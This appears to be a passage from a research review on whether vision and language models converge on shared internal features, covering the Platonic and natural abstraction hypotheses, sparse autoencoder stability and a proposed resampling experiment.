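Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures with the closest lists. We then find the ten captions closest to its caption and count how many of them belong to those ten pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reran this test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and found an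 overlap of 13.5%, or an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1.

Two text models can match much more closely. *vec2vec*, the method in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), learns to translate one text model's lists of numbers into another's without seeing the same text from both. When it translated from a model called Granite to one called GTR, the translated list was closest to the correct text's list 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct text ranked about 4,169th on average. vec2vec can succeed without matched examples only if the two models arrange texts in nearly the same shape.

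The same experiment shows that average similarity can be misleading. When translating from Granite to another model, GTE, a standard matching method produced lists with an average similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones, almost as high as vec2vec's 0.87. But vec2vec ranked the correct text first 95% of the time, while the standard method almost never did.

### Corrections for size and scale

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why large models can look more alike than they are. First, large models use more numbers to describe each item. If two unrelated models each use d numbers for each of n items, many similarity scores have a baseline that grows with d/n, and this ratio was as high as 8 in the comparisons of pictures and captions. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other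 and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 12 layers give 288 chances of a lucky match, and doubling the number of layers in both gives 1,152.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, then repeated the analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one widely used measure of overall similarity, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the overlap between neighbours it stayed near 0.85.

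They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on distances, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the original. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that models in Huh and colleagues' idealised argument converge on distances, whereas two models can have identical neighbours at different distances. The differences in distance are large in practice. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the score fell to about 5% of its previous value when models also had to match closely on how similar two neighbours were.

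Koepke and colleagues argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because there is no closer match. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The overlap between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models was still between 35% and 62%, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. When they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, the overlap between pictures and captions remained stable as the collection grew.

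Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so Koepke and colleagues also tried descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved at first but stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. When they compared how the models ranked all the distances between pictures, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51% to 58% as well as two good vision models did. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77% to 85%. So the models share some fine detail, but they don't arrange the whole set of pictures in the same way.

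They also tested 55 language models to see whether the convergence continues as models improve. The newer models did not become more similar to DINOv2 as their scores on reasoning tests rose, although the original trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction.

Abstract features tended to outlast details under gentle resampling, so if survival determined which features models share, we would expect them to share broad categories. But people write captions about categories because categories interest them, and that would produce the same result.

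### Agreement that comes from training

Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to redundancy in the world. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) studied networks whose layers only multiply and add, placed between two fixed transformations. They proved that two such networks that differ in size and training data end up with the same representation in every layer, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't agree in this way, so the agreement must come from the training method.

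Suppose, for example, that a network has to output the two numbers it receives, and each of its two layers multiplies each number by an adjustable weight. The first layer could multiply the first number by 10 and the second layer could divide it by 10. The output would be correct, but the first number would dominate every distance measured between the first layer's outputs. Setting every weight to 1 would also give the correct output, and the two numbers would count equally in those distances.

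The standard training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. If the examples are noisy, every batch disturbs the weights, and the average squared disturbance for each number is proportional to the sum of the squares of its two weights. That sum is 100.01 for weights of 10 and 1/10, but 2 for two weights of 1. The noise therefore penalizes unbalanced solutions and pushes different networks towards the same balanced one.

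According to a summary of Ziyin and Chuang's proof, the networks may not agree if training uses all the data at every step, which removes the noise, or if they learn from unrelated data. Real networks are not linear, so we don't know how much of their similarity arises this way. But the theorem means agreement between models isn't enough to show that they have found natural concepts.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

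To find which features recur, we first have to divide a model's internal activity into features. Researchers usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents the activity using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They often treat each entry as a feature of the model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several dictionaries on the same model, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the entries' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of their entries for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the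 other eight.

Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Since both dictionaries described the same model, this disagreement came entirely from the tool. If we compared one dictionary from each of two models, we could easily mistake such a disagreement for a difference between the models.

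Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry reappeared. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth in at most 5%. These proportions depend on the matching rule. This study allowed several entries to match the same one, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

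An artificial example suggests why unstable entries fail to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but their directions within it differed, so an entry from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. LeJEPA can mix hidden variables in a similar way.

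In GPT-2, too, the unstable entries from different dictionaries occupied much the same region. Its effective size was about 60% of the available dimensions, so the overlap is fairly weak evidence that the dictionaries found the same concepts. Still, the overlap is a reason to compare groups of entries as well as individual ones before concluding that a feature is missing.

An older dictionary design had almost no unstable entries, but it captured 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activity, compared with 89% for the standard design in the study. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling entries from several dictionaries, keeping those that reappeared most often and training the new dictionary briefly. With longer training alone, about 8% of the entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. To make dictionaries more consistent, other researchers have tied the entries to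 real examples or imposed an order on them.

Consistency can also be an artefact. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which probably helped another team find matching features in neighbouring layers. A better check is to train dictionaries on a network with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this, most of the stable entries disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well.

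Wang and colleagues have matched dictionary entries between language models with different designs. Training a single dictionary on several models, as Thasarathan and colleagues did with a small group of vision models, avoids this matching step. We still have to check that each entry in a joint dictionary responds to the same inputs in every model and affects what each model does.

### What the shared features have in common

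Frequency, rather than survival, could explain which features are shared. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, stable entries were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active entries were shared and the rarest were not, although some unshared entries were active more often than entries found in every dictionary. A dictionary has more examples of a frequent feature to learn from, so the feature could be easier to find again even if it lasts only briefly.

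Automatic descriptions also mentioned a "phrase" more often for stable entries (32%, compared with 4% for unstable ones) and a "substring" less often (11%, compared with 39%). Removing stable entries damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to allow for their lower frequency. Information about a phrase probably survives longer than information about a word fragment when a single token changes. But the study didn't measure survival, and the stable entries were also more frequent and more useful for prediction.

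In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks that differed in their starting weights, design or training task. Each dimension was a *principal component*, one of the directions along which a layer's activity varies, ordered from most variation to least. They scored each dimension by how well other networks' activity predicted it. Most dimensions were specific to one network, but nearly all the networks shared a small group.

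The shared dimensions were also the easiest to predict from human brain scans. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, the correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how well brain scans predicted it was 0.61. It fell to 0.29 after Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance, so much of the relationship came from high-variance dimensions. One reader, in the forum post *universal dimensions of visual representation*, thought the study was among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. However, untrained networks also shared some dimensions, because natural images have regular patterns that even random filters pick up. These dimensions matched the brain scans less well than those that trained networks shared.

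The closest existing evidence about survival comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. Using 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object, they described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions. They measured how consistently each of the 8,100 dimensions reappeared in the other models. They also calculated what share of each dimension's variance was between kinds of object rather than among photographs of the same kind.

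That share also measures survival. If we replace each photograph with a randomly chosen one of the 12 of the same object, the correlation between a dimension's old and new values is exactly the share of variance that lies between kinds of object. Repeating the replacement doesn't change the correlation, because the kind of object stays the same. Even a random dimension would score about 0.08, because the original photograph is one of the 12. The share averaged about 0.78 for the tenth of dimensions that recurred most and about 0.29 for the tenth that recurred least. Across all dimensions, its rank correlation with recurrence was 0.63.

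This result is encouraging for the survival criterion, but people chose the categories, so the replacement preserves human concepts by design. The result may mean only that vision models share features that follow human categories, since many of these models learned the categories from human labels. Resampling pictures without labels would be a fairer test.

Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted how much its dimensions recurred. A dimension's contribution to the model's own similarity structure didn't predict its recurrence either (the correlation was 0.01), which makes it harder to explain their result by variance alone.

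### Simplicity and training objectives

Networks also represent easy features more strongly than hard ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity.

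Teaching the hard fact first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), concludes that learning order doesn't fully explain the preference for easy features. A hard fact can have several internal representations. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on but not both, or by checking separately for the first alone and the second alone. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), easy features also produce more consistent representations from one training run to the next, so simplicity could make a feature more likely to recur.

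Simplicity and survival are difficult to separate in this experiment. If the 32 inputs are independent and we redraw one at random at each step, the easy fact, which depends on one input, survives for about 31 steps. The hard fact depends on four inputs and is lost when we redraw any of them, so it survives for between seven and eight steps. In a study of natural data, long-lived features could therefore recur across models because they are easy to compute rather than because they survive.

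The training objective also matters, but results differ between measures. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of pictures to test whether the pairs of models that were most similar on one set were also the most similar on another. Similarities among models trained without labels carried over more reliably than those among classifiers or models trained on pictures with text. The models' design and size had much less effect.

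This measures whether comparisons between models carry over to new pictures, not how many features the models share. Mahner and colleagues found no single training choice that explained the differences among models in shared dimensions. In a group of 23 networks with the same design and data, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, but all 23 scored fairly low.

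In another comparison, contrastive methods, which group different views of the same picture, produced more widely shared dimensions than other methods that don't use labels. We would expect this if survival matters, because contrastive training favours features that persist between views. But the comparison included only ten networks, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

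### Attempts to test the hypothesis directly

Wentworth originally planned experiments to test all three parts of his hypothesis. To test the claim that different minds converge, he proposed training a system in a simulated world whose natural abstractions were known, then looking for those abstractions inside the system. In the 2021 project update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he explained why he had not reached that stage.

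The main obstacle was calculating which information remains relevant at a distance. An exact calculation would have required averaging over every possible value of a huge number of unobserved details, and even writing down the answer could take a table that grows exponentially with the number of variables. He had a method that worked for linear systems and hoped to approximate more complicated systems by linear ones. This didn't work for chaotic systems, because finding out what chaos erases requires following the system beyond the small region where a linear approximation is accurate.

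After six months he had mathematical results, including the telephone theorem, instead of experiments. He thought he was close to a program that could take a simulation and output its natural abstractions. Later informal tests on small networks gave mixed results. In a classifier of handwritten digits, a few misclassified or barely recognised images dominated every effect. An attempt to translate features between image generators trained on the same data went better.

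Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work, and the success of combining parts of separately trained networks, as evidence that AI systems converge on common internal representations. This evidence supports the convergence but not their theory's explanation of it, since the networks might agree because of simplicity, similar data or the training method.

No experiment has yet settled whether survival predicts which features models share. Kang and colleagues used chains to measure how quickly different layers change, but did not match individual features between models. The studies of recurrence matched features without resampling the data.

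### A design for a decisive test

The experiment proposed below would measure survival and sharing for the same features. Its details would need a pilot study.

1. Choose several language models that different teams have trained, and a further model to do the resampling. Train at least ten dictionaries for each of the models we want to compare, with different seeds, and keep only the features that recur within the same model. Also keep groups of unstable entries that together occupy a recurring region.
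2. Start chains from many thousands of real passages. At each step, hide one token and refill it given the others. Record every feature's average activity over the passage, and calculate its survival time.
3. On passages that played no part in training the dictionaries, correlate each feature's activity with that of every feature in another model and take the best match. Repeat this with the passages shuffled, to find out how good the best match would be by luck.
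4. Test whether survival times predict the quality of the matches among features with similar frequency, variance and usefulness for prediction, using dictionaries of the same size.

Step 1 uses a separate resampling model because a model can preserve only the information it detects. If one of the models under comparison did the resampling, features it hadn't learned would disappear quickly from its chains, and survival would predict that model's features because of how we set up the experiment. We should also repeat the experiment with a different resampler to check how much survival times depend on which one we use.

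The chains need to be much longer than Kang and colleagues' text chains, which broke down too soon to distinguish long-lived features from very long-lived ones. Chains from stronger models may last longer. We could also divide each passage into two or three large pieces and redraw one whole piece at a time. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that establishing a match between two agents' latents requires a latent to be recoverable from only two or three such pieces. The ranking of features can change with the amount of text redrawn, so we should choose that amount in advance or report results for several amounts.

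Shuffling the passages in step 3 corrects for the size of the dictionaries. Suppose we compare a feature with 16,384 unrelated ones on 1,000 passages. If the activities roughly follow bell curves, the best match will have a correlation of about 0.13 by chance. With 131,072 candidates, it will be about 0.14. Rare features can produce much higher chance correlations because they are active on so few passages.

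The controls in step 4 could change the conclusion completely. If survival and sharing have a correlation of 0.4, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with frequency, the correlation that remains after we allow for frequency is

(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.06.

Simplicity is harder to control for. We can measure it approximately by how early in training a feature appears, for models whose developers have published intermediate versions. We should also repeat the analysis on several kinds of text, because Ciernik and colleagues found that similarities between models don't always carry over from one dataset to another.

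If many features are shared but short-lived, survival isn't necessary for sharing. There is already some evidence of this, since Balcells and colleagues found beliefs about the same short-lived hidden states in several language models. Researchers have also long known that vision models share detectors for edges and colours, and a small change can remove an edge from a particular place in a picture.

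If many features last a long time but appear in only one model, survival isn't enough to predict that models will share a feature. Payment card numbers may be a good place to look for such features, because a network has little reason to represent most of their digits. To find them, we would have to search the text itself for information that survives, for example by training a probe to tell which passage a chain started from. A test that began only with features from the models' dictionaries would miss anything that none of the models had learned.

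We could also separate survival from simplicity and usefulness in a much smaller experiment, based on Lampinen and colleagues' method. Suppose each example has two halves. The first contains two random bits, A and B. The second contains four bits, which are random except that their sum is odd exactly when A is 1. If we redraw one half at a time, the half we keep always determines A, so A survives every redraw, but B is lost the first time we redraw the first half.

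Suppose we train many networks to report both A and B, which are equally easy to read and equally useful for the task. The networks could also get A from the sum, but the sum is so much harder to compute that they should have little reason to use it. Contrastive training on the two halves wouldn't answer the question, because it would favour A automatically. If the networks trained to report both bits represent A more strongly or more consistently than B, survival has an effect of its own. If they represent both bits equally strongly and consistently, the link between survival and sharing in natural data probably comes from simplicity, frequency or usefulness.
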